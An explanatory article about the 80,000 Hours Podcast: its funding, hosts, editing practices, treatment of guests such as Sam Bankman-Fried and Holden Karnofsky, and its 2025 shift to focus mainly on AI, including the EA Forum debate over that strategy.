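# The 80,000 Hours Podcast as a channel for AI safety ideas and career advice

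## What is the 80,000 Hours Podcast?

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview show from 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Since 2017 its hosts have talked, usually for hours, with people who work on large global problems, and have asked them what listeners could do to help. For years those problems included pandemics, nuclear war, factory farming and global poverty, but by 2026 most new episodes were about artificial intelligence.

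Three terms come up constantly on the podcast. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution or more. It is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, though people at 80,000 Hours often use the two terms almost interchangeably. AI safety is the technical and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

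### The organisation behind the show

The name refers to the length of a career of forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded the organisation, which began as a lecture and became a student society, then a nonprofit, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*. It developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to ask how to do the most good. MacAskill also co-founded Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism, two of the movement's main institutions. Niel Bowerman, chief executive of 80,000 Hours since January 2024, also co-founded the Centre.

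The career advice reflects the same way of thinking and tends to contradict what graduates usually hear. The Hoover Institution's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026) summarises some of the claims Todd made when he discussed his book of that advice on the economics podcast EconTalk: following your passion is a trap, a large salary barely affects happiness, and a doctor does less good than most people assume. Giving What We Can's *80,000 Hours* (2024) describes the intended audience as graduates aged 20 to 35 and notes that all the programmes are free.

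In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours sorts these six programmes by purpose. The website, the podcast and a video team inform people about problems and careers, while one-to-one advising, a job board and a headhunting service are meant to move people into jobs. The website had 6.6 million visits in 2024. The job board lists about 5,000 roles a year, and advisers hold around 1,400 calls.

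Headhunting staff draw up lists of promising candidates for employers. They began in 2018 and stopped in January 2021, partly because early data suggested that advising was better value. They started again in 2023. By then they knew more people and more openings, and they had come to think transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, which made a programme with quick results more attractive. From 491 searches since the restart, the organisation had learnt of 24 placements in which its search made some difference.

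All of this cost about $10.4 million in 2024 and took the equivalent of some 37 full-time staff and contractors, according to the organisation's own figures. It warns that keeping its review short made the picture rosier than a fuller account would have been.

80,000 Hours regards safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI as the most pressing problem, and under a strategy announced in early 2025 it puts its proactive effort there. Until 1 April 2025 it belonged to the Effective Ventures Foundation, an EA charity that had to find new leadership after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. 80,000 Hours lent its chief executive to lead the foundation, and he did not return. 80,000 Hours now consists of a company that runs the programmes and a charity that takes donations and owns the intellectual property.

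The show depends on those donations. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts the total received by January 2026 at about £45 million. More than £20 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. No other named donor has given as much as £1 million. Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, are both listed as giving between £100,000 and £400,000, with Bankman-Fried's gifts made before 2017. 80,000 Hours says it has accepted no corporate donations in exchange for promotion. One of its directors, Alex Lawsen, also works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving.

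Donations fund the podcast, so its hosts can include advice that only a few listeners will use. Rob Wiblin, who founded the podcast, said in a behind-the-scenes interview 80,000 Hours released in 2022 that a news outlet dependent on advertising or subscriptions loses audience when it turns from an interesting topic to what one particular kind of person should do about it. He said he could spend the last half hour of an interview on such advice, knowing that perhaps six people would act on it, and still cover his costs. This funding model relies on a few donors, and on one far more than the rest.

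### How the show began

Wiblin is an Australian economist who worked in government agencies and then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism before joining 80,000 Hours in 2015 as head of research. His team had settled on five or ten global problems and wanted to know what a newcomer to each should do. Reading helped only a little because the people already doing the work had the useful knowledge, so Wiblin kept interviewing them and summarizing their answers in articles.

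He found it laborious to boil the conversations down into articles, and wondered why he couldn't just put the recordings online instead. He has joked that the podcast was born "primarily out of laziness", but it also reflects an editorial idea that a long conversation with a practitioner can be more useful to someone choosing a career than a researcher's summary of it.

The podcast's first episode came out in June 2017, according to the *80,000 Hours Podcast* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The past guests the entry lists suggest the show's early range: the philosophers Peter Singer and David Chalmers, the economist Tyler Cowen, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Bankman-Fried. The podcast covered AI from early on, alongside other topics.

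Wiblin made roughly the first fourteen episodes alone. Todd then asked Keiran Harris, who had been copy-editing for the website and had never worked on a podcast, to help. Harris describes the two of them as having become a small organisation within the organisation. He recalls that the early web pages were very bare and that Wiblin was stiff and serious on air. Wiblin agrees that he had been trying to sound like a radio presenter. The conversations became looser with practice, and Harris spent his time polishing transcripts, adding links and working more closely with guests. 80,000 Hours still credited him as producer in the show's listing in January 2025, but his name was gone from the listing later that year.

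### The hosts

Luisa Rodriguez gradually became the second host, and 80,000 Hours does not seem to have announced a start date. Its *Author archive* for her lists one interview in June 2022, about rebuilding civilisation after a catastrophe, and then regular interviews from February 2023. That September, she and Wiblin jointly asked the EA Forum for guest suggestions in *Who should we interview for The 80,000 Hours Podcast?* (Rodriguez and Wiblin, 2023). She had earlier been MacAskill's chief of staff and helped research his book *What We Owe the Future*. Her interviews in 2023 and 2024 covered insect sentience, vaccines and the abolition of slavery as well as AI regulation.

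For eight years Wiblin hosted the podcast, managed its team and set its strategy, which limited how much the show could grow. In November 2025 the team announced in *Changes to the 80k podcast* that someone else would lead on strategy so that he could concentrate on hosting, and that a third host would probably join in the new year.

Zershaaneh Qureshi's first interview, with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, came out in December 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' dated archive of her work. The organisation added her to its public list of hosts between mid-March and the start of May 2026, and on 8 June she introduced herself on the EA Forum in *Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast* (Qureshi, 2026). She had studied mathematics and philosophy, then spent three years in the water industry, mostly working on desalination. She moved to AI risk in late 2023, first to research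 when transformative AI might arrive and then to write for 80,000 Hours.

Tom Reed followed in the summer, though his exact starting date is unclear. In late May, 80,000 Hours named only Wiblin, Rodriguez and Qureshi on Apple Podcasts. By August it had added Reed to the show's description on TuneIn, and Lawfare also listed him as a co-host that month on its contributor page, *Tom Reed*. He came from GovAI, a research group on AI governance, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Qureshi and Reed, the two newest hosts, had both worked on AI before joining, whereas Wiblin came from economics and Rodriguez from research on which causes and charities do the most good.

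### What an episode is like, and where to find it

A typical episode is a two- to four-hour interview with one guest. Some run longer, and some come out in two parts. Each has time-stamped chapters and a full transcript with links to further reading.

Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which 80,000 Hours lists on the app Castbox, illustrates the podcast's format. They discussed mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what an AI system is doing from the numbers inside it. The first part lasts about three hours and has thirty chapters. It begins with what the field is and why Nanda changed his mind about it, then covers successes and complaints in some technical detail. The last four chapters are about who should join the field, how to start, how to keep up and who is hiring. A second part deals mostly with Nanda's career and his advice to junior researchers.

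Since late 2024 the team has planned its interviews for video first, with audio alongside. It has also begun to release much shorter explainers, in which a host speaks to camera without a guest. In April 2026, for instance, Wiblin spent 21 minutes going through 303 pages of documents about Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The explainers appear on the same feed as the interviews, along with compilations, article readings, reruns and occasional episodes from other podcasts. Normally only the interviews are numbered, so the episode numbers understate the total output. The podcast had 330 items on Castbox at the start of May 2026, and interview number 244 came out later that month.

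The main feed has several relatives, and they are easy to confuse.

In 2022, 80,000 Hours launched a second podcast, *80k After Hours*, for conversations among staff, experiments in format, material for narrow audiences such as high-school students, and episodes that were simply fun. The interview about the show's origins also appeared there. In May 2026, the podcast directory PlayPodcasts listed 109 episodes, most of them between 22 and 44 minutes long, with none released in the previous ten months.

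*The 80,000 Hours Podcast on Artificial Intelligence* collects ten existing interviews from the main show for people new to the subject. 80,000 Hours (2023) introduced it with a trailer in September and updated the selection in June 2026. 80,000 Hours calls it a "crash course". The opening interview, with MacAskill on how AI might compress a century of progress into a decade, lasts almost four hours. Listeners can also choose to receive one episode a week by email. Two bonus items cover article readings and how to move into an AI career. *Launching Effective Altruism* announced an earlier selection from the archive, on ten global problems, as a companion to one that introduced effective altruism.

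*AI in Context* is a YouTube channel, separate from the podcast, that 80,000 Hours' video team launched on 9 July 2025. Its presenter is Aric Floyd, a former film and television actor. The channel's first long film, which runs 34 minutes and covers a scenario of rapid AI progress called *AI 2027*, drew over three million views in a month, but this figure doesn't measure the podcast's audience.

### From "pressing problems" to "artificial intelligence"

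Throughout 2025, the podcast's listing described the show as "unusually in-depth conversations about the world's most pressing problems" and what listeners could do to solve them. Castbox still showed that text on 12 March 2026. By 1 May, a new line had replaced it: "The most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else."

Unlike the old line, the new one names a single subject, AI, and does not promise to tell listeners what they can do. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours had the new line at the top of the podcast's page on its website, but in older text further down, under "What can I expect?", it still promised long talks about pressing problems in general and about "how you can use your career to solve them".

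## How are the interviews made, and how hard do they press the guest?

Guests on The 80,000 Hours Podcast have been able to read the questions before the interview and cut any of their remarks before the episode's release. Wiblin calls the interviews collaborations. He thinks people explain themselves better when they feel safe. That is plausible for a researcher describing her work, but less so for someone with a company or fortune to protect.

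Wiblin and Keiran Harris explained their methods in the same behind-the-scenes interview in which they described the show's origins. Two members of Georgetown University's effective altruism group recorded it for their own podcast, and 80,000 Hours later used it as the first of three episodes to launch *80k After Hours*. The launch was in late February 2022, going by *Introducing 80k After Hours* (2022) and the short welcome that 80,000 Hours put on the new feed on 24 February. The interview is probably from 2021, since Wiblin says in it that he started the show four years earlier.

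### From guest list to finished episode

At the start of each quarter, Wiblin and Harris decided which topics they wanted and looked for gaps. They were wary of topics in the news because they hoped an episode would still be worth hearing years later, though they made an exception for COVID. When an author had a new book out, they preferred to wait, listen to the author's interviews on other shows, and then ask about what was missing.

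Wiblin also avoided politicians, whom he thought too practised at revealing nothing. He avoided people running large institutions too, because they would have to cut anything interesting in case it got them fired. He would note their names and wait for them to resign or retire. The show still books former officials. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours released Tom Reed's interview with Julian Gewirtz, who handled China and Taiwan on President Biden's National Security Council.

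The host's own opinions affect the guest list too. Wiblin, who is fairly pro-market, said he wished he had found more guests to argue against markets. He struggled because he looked for guests he thought would persuade him, and he rarely found the arguments persuasive. He named the economist Mushtaq Khan as a happy exception. This filter matters a good deal if the interviewer is going to be gentle with every guest.

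Preparation was heavy, and Harris said they often had five to ten pages of questions left over. They looked for questions the guest had not been asked elsewhere. If the guest had a standard lecture, they sometimes opened the episode with a recording of it so the conversation could begin where the lecture stopped. Harris's main advice to guests was to pause every couple of minutes and let Wiblin speak, since academics tend to slip into monologue. Harris complained that Wiblin made this worse by asking two questions at once.

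Recording times varied widely. The writer Cal Newport recorded for two hours, and Harris cut almost nothing. With some other guests, the team recorded for ten hours or more, over several sessions, to get a two-hour episode. Harris thought the extra time was worthwhile because it let the team invite people with excellent ideas who had never done a podcast.

An audio engineer, Ben Cordell, first took out the filler words and false starts. Harris then cut unproductive questions and moved the most engaging material to the front, so the opening minutes of an episode might come from the third hour of the conversation. The practical advice to listeners usually came last. Harris disliked hearing anyone say "as we were talking about earlier" because it made a passage harder to move. Guests received a transcript and could delete passages or record them again. According to Harris, the team never used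 anything a guest didn't want used.

All this makes guests sound cleverer than they are in person, as both men admitted. Wiblin said the show cuts their stupid remarks, covers the subject they know best and often interviews them when their work is going well. He meant to reassure listeners who felt inadequate compared with the guests, but the same warning applies to anyone who judges an argument by how fluently a guest makes it.

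The podcast had a team of four at the time, including Wiblin. The Gewirtz episode credits six video editors, two producers and two coordinators. Katy Moore, who used to prepare the transcripts, is the only one of the original four among them. 80,000 Hours may well have changed some of the rules too. Interviews still come out long after they are recorded. Reed spoke to Gewirtz on 2 October, and the episode came out more than six weeks later. The newer explainers can appear within three days.

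### Why the interviews run so long

Wiblin argues that he gets more for his effort from a few long interviews than from many short ones, even though longer conversations take more editing. Before he can ask a good question, he has to read the guest's book, find a date and get them a decent microphone, which takes about as much work for a twenty-minute conversation as for a four-hour one.

Wiblin and Harris also think guests say different things in the third hour. A guest who has been on many podcasts will have about an hour of practised material, and when it runs out they have to think. By then Wiblin has also had time to raise an objection, hear the guest's answer and respond to it. He said the best content often came at this stage.

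Some listeners ask for a half-hour version. Wiblin suggests that the key points on the website may suit them better, though he concedes that an interviewer with unlimited time feels little pressure to choose the best question. He also worries that people may take a host too seriously after listening to him for many hours, and said he wasn't an expert on almost any of the topics he covered. Speakers on a podcast can also make claims without citing sources, and the links in the show's transcripts help only the people who open them.

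### One objection, then the listener decides

Wiblin found that when he flatly contradicted a guest, the guest usually repeated the original claim. So he settled on raising his objection, letting the guest reply, and moving on without saying whether the reply convinced him. He trusts the audience to decide, and would rather spend the time finding out what else the guest thinks.

Wiblin acknowledged that when he lets a weak answer pass, some people conclude that he agrees with it. But if he said he still disagreed, he would feel obliged to let the guest respond, and they would start repeating themselves again. He hoped that regular listeners would learn his views over time, but that doesn't help someone who listens to only one episode. He had also never staged a proper debate on the show, partly, he said, out of cowardice about disagreeing with someone in front of a large audience.

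### Candour for the guest, or cover?

The argument for letting guests cut their answers is that it helps them speak frankly. People who speak in public worry that a clumsy sentence will spread on social media, so as they answer a question they also imagine how someone might use the answer against them. Harris thought they would nearly always err towards caution, because a bad slip could be a disaster while being frank might make the interview 15% better. Once they know they can delete a slip, they can answer first and consider the risks later. Wiblin had noticed the difference when he was a guest on other people's shows.

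Giving guests the questions and a veto works best when they want the same thing as the audience. A biologist explaining her research wants listeners to understand it, and an interviewer who tries to catch her out will mostly get in the way. But a guest who runs a company may want to keep something from listeners. The questions and the veto help him do that, and listeners can't tell what he removed.

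Wiblin accepted part of this objection. He said the arrangement would sound ridiculous for a politician, and that there is good reason to sometimes ask very powerful people hard questions. Still, he suspected that even Biden might reveal more in a friendly interview, since trained speakers evade hostile questions and the audience gains little from watching them do it. I think how much the audience gains depends on whether the evasion stays in the edited interview, because listeners can learn from it only if they hear it.

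### Sam Bankman-Fried, 2022

Wiblin recorded his interview with Sam Bankman-Fried in February 2022, when Bankman-Fried was running FTX and was worth tens of billions of dollars. In his introduction, Wiblin called him the biggest single source of funding committed to projects in and around effective altruism. The two had known each other for years. Bankman-Fried was also a success story for 80,000 Hours. He recalled that Todd and MacAskill had advised him as a student and suggested, among other things, that he earn money to give away. Wiblin did not mention in the introduction or the conversation that Bankman-Fried had made early gifts to 80,000 Hours.

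Wiblin did ask Bankman-Fried awkward questions. He said that some people doubted Bankman-Fried would give his money away, and asked what might persuade them. Bankman-Fried said he had given away about $50 million to $100 million so far and invited people to check again in a year. Wiblin then added his own reason to trust him, saying that Bankman-Fried had no interest in yachts or fast cars.

A listener had asked whether it was healthy for one man to hold perhaps a third of the wealth committed to effective altruism, since people might avoid antagonising him. Bankman-Fried replied that he couldn't give anyone negative funding, and that people could look for money elsewhere. Here Wiblin pressed him further, suggesting that such a large donor should pay people to explain why he was wrong. Bankman-Fried said he was keen to do so.

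Another listener asked whether cryptocurrency had done more harm than good. Bankman-Fried thought his business was probably positive for the world, and said that most transfers on FTX used systems that needed little energy. Wiblin added in his defence that Bitcoin would exist without FTX. Wiblin was tougher on the technology, asking whether it was bad to encourage amateurs to trade, bringing up the risk of putting private messages on a permanent public record, and pressing for examples of useful businesses outside finance. Bankman-Fried conceded that there were basically none yet.

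The questions about how Bankman-Fried ran his companies were much softer. In his first answer, he volunteered that his biggest job was probably to stop FTX from becoming a "shitshow". Wiblin said this was a common challenge in organisations that grow quickly, and turned to his guest's recent testimony before Congress. Later he brought up the group of colleagues who had become disillusioned and left the trading firm, but asked how Bankman-Fried had coped personally. Bankman-Fried said it had helped to understand what had gone wrong, and Wiblin didn't ask what that was.

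Wiblin then skipped most of the recent history of FTX because Bankman-Fried had covered it in other interviews. The show's ordinary rule is not to repeat what a guest has said elsewhere. This usually serves listeners well, but here it led Wiblin away from the business on which all the promised donations depended.

The two men agreed about risk. Wiblin said that each extra million does less for a rich individual, but someone giving to good causes can keep finding uses for the money, and so should be far more willing to gamble. Bankman-Fried put the chance that he would end up giving less than $1 billion at under 10%. Neither discussed what customers would lose if FTX failed.

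FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and all the staff of its philanthropic fund resigned. Six days later, 80,000 Hours added a note to the transcript saying that the episode had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of an ambitious, high-impact career, and that "to say the least, we no longer endorse that." It kept the interview online, and Wiblin recorded a new introduction on 1 December (80,000 Hours, 2022). The episode notes also link to his reaction to the collapse and to a clarification of his views on risk, in which he discussed weaknesses in how the episode had dealt with risk.

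A hostile interviewer might not have found out what was wrong with FTX either. Members of Congress had questioned Bankman-Fried two months before the recording, and both he and Wiblin thought the lawmakers had done it well. Recommending Bankman-Fried was the more avoidable mistake. Wiblin vouched for his friend's motives, told listeners where to apply for his money, and asked very little about the company it came from.

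### Holden Karnofsky, 2025

Holden Karnofsky co-founded and ran Coefficient Giving before he joined Anthropic in 2025. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. Wiblin interviewed him over two days that July, mostly about projects that might make AI safer, and the show released the episode in October.

80,000 Hours disclosed the conflict of interest in the episode's description. The description says Karnofsky's marriage gives him a big financial stake in Anthropic's success, and that nobody could have seen him as independent wherever he worked. That is fair, but it also helps him by making his decision to take the job look less damaging to his credibility.

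Wiblin also raised Karnofsky's stake in the interview. In the version the show re-released in November 2026, the chapter on whether the stake biases Karnofsky begins at three hours and 42 minutes and lasts about four and a half minutes. The chapter on the case for working at Anthropic begins just before the half-hour mark and lasts nearly eleven minutes. The next chapter covers whether anyone can trust Anthropic, or any AI company, and later ones cover what would make Anthropic stop building AGI and whether it speaks up enough for strong regulation.

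Wiblin challenged Karnofsky about Anthropic early in the interview and about his personal stake late in it. The editors move passages around, so this order may have been their choice as much as Wiblin's. People who stopped listening after three hours, as many presumably did, heard the case for Anthropic but not the discussion of what Karnofsky stood to gain from it. A sentence about his stake at the start of the earlier chapter would have fixed this.

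### Jeremie Harris, 2026

On 5 November 2026 the show ran an interview from another podcast, *NonZero*, with Jeremie Harris. Harris runs the firm Gladstone AI and co-wrote a 2024 action plan on AI risk that the US State Department commissioned. He directed some of his criticism at Coefficient Giving.

He claimed that when Coefficient Giving dominated AI safety funding, it discouraged outsiders from briefing Washington, for fear that officials would hear that AI could be a powerful weapon and start a crash programme to build superintelligence. He also said that it had overestimated how long advanced AI would take to arrive, and that its grantees told it what it wanted to hear. He thought the field had been slow to engage with government as a result. Even so, he credited Coefficient Giving with getting the problem "much more right than almost anyone".

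In the episode's description, 80,000 Hours introduces the criticism and identifies Coefficient Giving as its largest funder in the same sentence. It also says that nobody paid for the cross-post. It says the team shared the interview because Harris's views on past mistakes in AI governance, among other things, were new to them, and cautions that not everyone will remember the history as he does.

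This is a clear disclosure, and producers afraid of their main donor could easily have ignored the interview. It is weaker evidence that the hosts would make such criticisms themselves, because another podcast had done the interview. The complaint about grantees also applies to 80,000 Hours, which is a grantee itself.

Eleven days later the show re-released the Karnofsky interview. The new description names him as the former head of Coefficient Giving and explains his stake in Anthropic, but leaves out that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

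## How did AI come to dominate the show?

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, the year before the podcast began. But for most of the show's history, its hosts spent far more time on other topics. AI became the show's main subject at the start of 2025, a few weeks before the organisation announced a strategy that made the change official.

### Counting the episodes

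The first interview, in June 2017, was with Miles Brundage on the shortage of AI policy experts. The third was with Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. After that, AI was one subject among many. Of the 34 numbered interviews that 80,000 Hours released in 2018, four were mainly about AI, and two of those were about how to get into the field as a safety researcher or an engineer. Other guests that year discussed voting systems, lab-grown meat and how to feed everyone after an asteroid strike.

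| Year | New episodes counted | Mainly about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34 | 4 | 12% |
| 2021 | 30 | 4 | 13% |
| 2024 | 36 | 10 to 12 | 28–33% |
| 2025 | 21 | 17 or 18 | 81–86% |
| 2026, to 6 August | 22 | 17 or 18 | 77–82% |

For 2018 to 2025, the table covers only numbered releases, so it leaves out reruns, article readings, compilations and bonus items. An episode counts as being about AI if AI is the main subject of its title or, where the title is vague, of the guest's argument. The ranges allow for episodes that are hard to classify, such as Ken Goldberg's 2024 interview on why robot butlers haven't arrived.

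The figures for the last two years are rougher. The 2025 count is based on the guests listed in the archive on 80,000 Hours' website and what they were known to have discussed, because the archive's main list does not give every title. The clear exceptions to the focus on AI that year were Ian Dunt on British government, Hugh White on American power and Andrew Snyder-Beattie on biological threats. In early 2026 the team stopped putting episode numbers in the podcast feed's titles, though it kept them on its website, so the 2026 row covers all new interviews and explainers in the feed listings on Moon FM and TuneIn. Those listings have a gap from 25 February to 30 March and end on 6 August.

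AI's share fluctuated between those years. In 2023, in the months after ChatGPT made AI front-page news, ten of the 13 interviews released from early May to the start of September were about AI. Over the whole year, the share was a little under half. It then fell, and only one of the last ten interviews of 2024 was mainly about AI. That interview concerned OpenAI's plan to escape control by its nonprofit. The others covered topics including ageing, housing and the surprising abilities of fish.

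AI came to dominate the show at the start of 2025. Every new item on the feed from 1 January to 19 March was about AI, while the episodes on nuclear weapons, deworming and the philosophy of probability were reruns. The new items included two "emergency" episodes on the legal fight over OpenAI. The team had last used "emergency" in a title in March 2020, for COVID.

In the behind-the-scenes interview, Wiblin said people might suspect the show of having given AI a hugely disproportionate share of its early episodes. He thought anyone who checked the episode list would be surprised there wasn't more on AI, and the count supports this. He was more worried that the show had done too much on pandemics.

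In the same interview, which 80,000 Hours released in 2022, Harris said he thought the variety of problems showed listeners that the hosts weren't entirely sure what was best to work on and might change their minds. He also liked to think of each episode as a raffle ticket, because someone who had never thought about voting reform might listen for 90 minutes and discover that they wanted to work on it. On this view, it made sense to rank AI first and still give most of the airtime to other problems.

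Listeners seem to have enjoyed the variety too. In a 2018 update covering two months of releases, 80,000 Hours reported that the three most popular pieces, by downloads and listening time, were about aliens, the case against education and voting reform. Its advisory group gave the highest rating to Allan Dafoe's interview on the global politics of AI. At least in this short period, the advisers and the audience already wanted somewhat different things.

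The back catalogue still reflects the earlier show, and about two-thirds of its episodes have no AI label. In May 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Selected episodes* listed 49 episodes under artificial intelligence. By July 2026, the archive had 90 under AI, out of 277. 80,000 Hours reorganised its topic labels between those dates and can give an episode several labels, so new episodes may not account for the whole increase.

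### The strategy of March 2025

In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published on 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025) gave three reasons for concentrating on AI. He thought it plausible that the leading companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of his colleagues would have predicted five years earlier. He also thought there was a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms settled, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people do so.

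For the first of these, Bowerman pointed to forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of what might limit further progress, and the views of people inside AI companies. He also cited a review by Zershaaneh Qureshi, who later became a host of the podcast, of the arguments for and against early AGI.

The Metaculus forecast was the weakest part of this evidence. David Mathers, a commenter on the announcement, pointed out that an AI system could meet the question's criteria by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person. None of this would show that it could do a knowledge worker's job, which involves keeping a project going for weeks and learning new tasks along the way. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy, but he had included it mainly to show how much expectations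 had changed. He said that 80,000 Hours internally used Google DeepMind's definition: a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The announcement gave much less support for the third premise, that 80,000 Hours can move many people into useful AI work. It mostly assumed that this empirical claim was true.

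The strategy affected the podcast more than some of the other programmes. Advisers had already been prioritising people interested in AI, whereas the podcast had been "covering a variety of topics", according to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Luisa Rodriguez told commenters that only about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and that this didn't match the urgency the team felt. She tentatively expected about 80% of episodes to focus on AI over the next two years. Two weeks later Bowerman repeated that figure and put the average for the previous two years at about 40%, which is close to what the titles suggest. In November 2025 the team still expected about 80% for the foreseeable future.

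Bowerman asked staff to judge an idea by how much the work would help AI go better, rather than by how closely it related to AI. Episodes on other subjects can pass this test, such as one on pandemics if AI makes engineered pandemics more likely. He said the team would also have to decide which guests might be worth inviting for the size of the audience they brought. He gave mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, as an example of a topic that might be important enough to cover even without a direct link to AI. The podcast ran an interview about them in January 2026.

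Old episodes would stay online. In January and February 2026, 80,000 Hours reran interviews on the abolition of slavery and on why people are so vulnerable to depression. These reruns make the feed look more varied than the new episodes are. Rodriguez, who had made many of the episodes on animals and global health, said she was very sad to do less of that work but endorsed the decision.

Bowerman set a fairly high bar for changing course again, but did not say what evidence would meet it. He said the organisation might reconsider if it learned something new about the likely path of AI or about whether the strategy was working, and that staff would try to identify warning signs in advance. He also promised to revisit the priorities after 2025.

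The first premise was soon tested. In an explainer released in February 2026, Wiblin said that expectations of early AGI had spread through the AI world at the start of 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but that forecasts had then shifted to even later dates than before the excitement. If he is right, 80,000 Hours announced its strategy around the peak of that excitement. Wiblin still thought the pessimists were wrong, and he titled his last chapter "Even long timelines are short now".

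That defence works if the strategy depends only on AGI arriving within a couple of decades. It works less well for the claim that 80,000 Hours had to act immediately, which was its main reason for accepting the downsides of a narrower focus. By November 2026 the show was reporting that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in a year, so the early dates may yet look reasonable.

### Should there have been a separate brand?

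The announcement drew a long and mostly polite argument on the EA Forum. In the comment with the most votes, a user called Rockwell said the new direction was valuable, even exciting, but wanted it to have its own name. She preferred to keep at least a small version of the old 80,000 Hours and launch the AI work as a sister organisation.

Her main point was that 80,000 Hours had spent 13 years building its old brand by refining its advice, earning trust and climbing the search results, and she doubted that smaller projects could replace it soon. People could come to it with any concern and find a way to do something useful, even if they weren't ready to accept one particular view of the future. She also argued that the narrowing might be a mistake even for someone who cared only about AI. If transformative AI was five years away, the world would need its nuclear and pandemic experts to do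 their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that the organisation had considered a separate website and might still build one, but first had to decide what to do with its existing staff, site and programmes. He said the existing site didn't convey how urgent the staff thought AI was, and they wanted to be honest about that. He agreed with Rockwell about nuclear and biological risks, and said work on them could still fall within the strategy.

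Fenwick saw the change as less of a break than she did, because 80,000 Hours had put AI first for years and would keep its general career guide. He acknowledged that a narrower focus might lose the traditional audience and could even reduce the organisation's effect on AI. But a broad focus might miss new audiences and would misrepresent what the staff believed.

I find the point about honesty a persuasive reason to say more about AI, but it doesn't settle whether to do so under the old name. Arden Koehler, who led the website, gave the more practical reason that a second site would take a lot of work and time to build an audience, and the team thought it had little time. Yet less than four months later 80,000 Hours launched *AI in Context* as a separate video channel, and its first long film drew millions of views within a month, so a new brand can evidently grow fast, at least on YouTube.

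A user called zdgroff made a broader objection, even though he worked on AI full-time and thought it was probably the most pressing problem. He argued that the movement's central organisations shouldn't put everything into one cause, because nobody should be that confident about which cause is most important. He thought 80,000 Hours was an especially bad candidate for this because it attracts people through a general interest in doing good, and because other groups follow its lead.

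Part of his case was that ranking the prevention of human extinction above all other causes seemed to require longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, and perhaps also fanaticism, the willingness to let tiny probabilities of vast outcomes outweigh everything else. Many philosophers regard fanaticism as a sign that an argument has gone wrong. Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were high enough to come first without it, though one might still have to care somewhat about future people. Much therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and zdgroff said that although forecasters now expected AGI sooner, the case for it being an existential risk had not obviously grown stronger.

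He also cited a survey of the effective altruism community. Most respondents did not rank existential risk as their top cause, and about 30% said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their own top cause. This is a reason to worry about recruitment, although respondents had already joined a movement, and podcast listeners may be less attached to one cause. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink. She hoped to gain other listeners, including older people and people who respond to urgency, and thought the overall effect could still be larger because some careers do so much more good than others.

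Another staff member, Chana Messinger, was excited to see an organisation act on its beliefs but listed ways it could be wrong. It might put off part of its audience, misjudge the size of the risk, or damage the community that supplied its future recruits, which she called "eating the seed corn".

Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, said his group would probably stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for general advice. Some commenters thought the change made the organization more honest. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who later appeared on the show, replied to another commenter who had a similar worry to Birnbaum's. He thought that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice led, it was far better to say so than to appear open to everything.

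Geoffrey Miller criticised 80,000 Hours from the other direction. He thought talk of helping AGI "go well" assumed that someone could build it safely, and he wanted the organisation to campaign to stop its development. Koehler was less pessimistic than Miller about AI and thought stopping it was less likely to work, but said that working out how a pause might succeed would fit the strategy. In November 2026 Wiblin released an explainer that included ideas for making a ban on superintelligence workable.

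A user called Forumite argued more specifically about the podcast, saying that one appearance could bring a neglected problem new interest, talent and money. He gave Meghan Barrett's 2024 interview on insects as an example. He doubted that people drawn to such causes would otherwise have put the same effort into AI safety. If so, each dropped topic would be a loss with little gain beyond the staff time it freed. He suggested letting other groups make episodes for the feed, with 80,000 Hours keeping a veto. Rodriguez assured him that other subjects would still appear, but less often.

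Another user, JWS, asked for more guests who doubted the organisation's view of AGI. Without them, he said, outsiders might see the change as suspicious agreement among friends. He suggested nine people, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the AI researcher François Chollet, but none of them appears in the July 2026 guest list. The show has had other sceptical guests. In 2025, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord questioned how much AI companies' favourite graphs really show. But Ord is a founding figure of effective altruism, and JWS was asking for people less connected to the movement.

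### Longer staff lists, shorter episodes

In the second half of 2025, Michelle Hutchinson, who had worked on one-to-one career advising, became the podcast's director and took over strategy from Wiblin. That November, 80,000 Hours argued in *Changes to the 80k podcast* that more people with power were having to make decisions about AI without any background in the technology. It wanted the podcast to inform what they did in their current jobs, as well as help people choose new ones.

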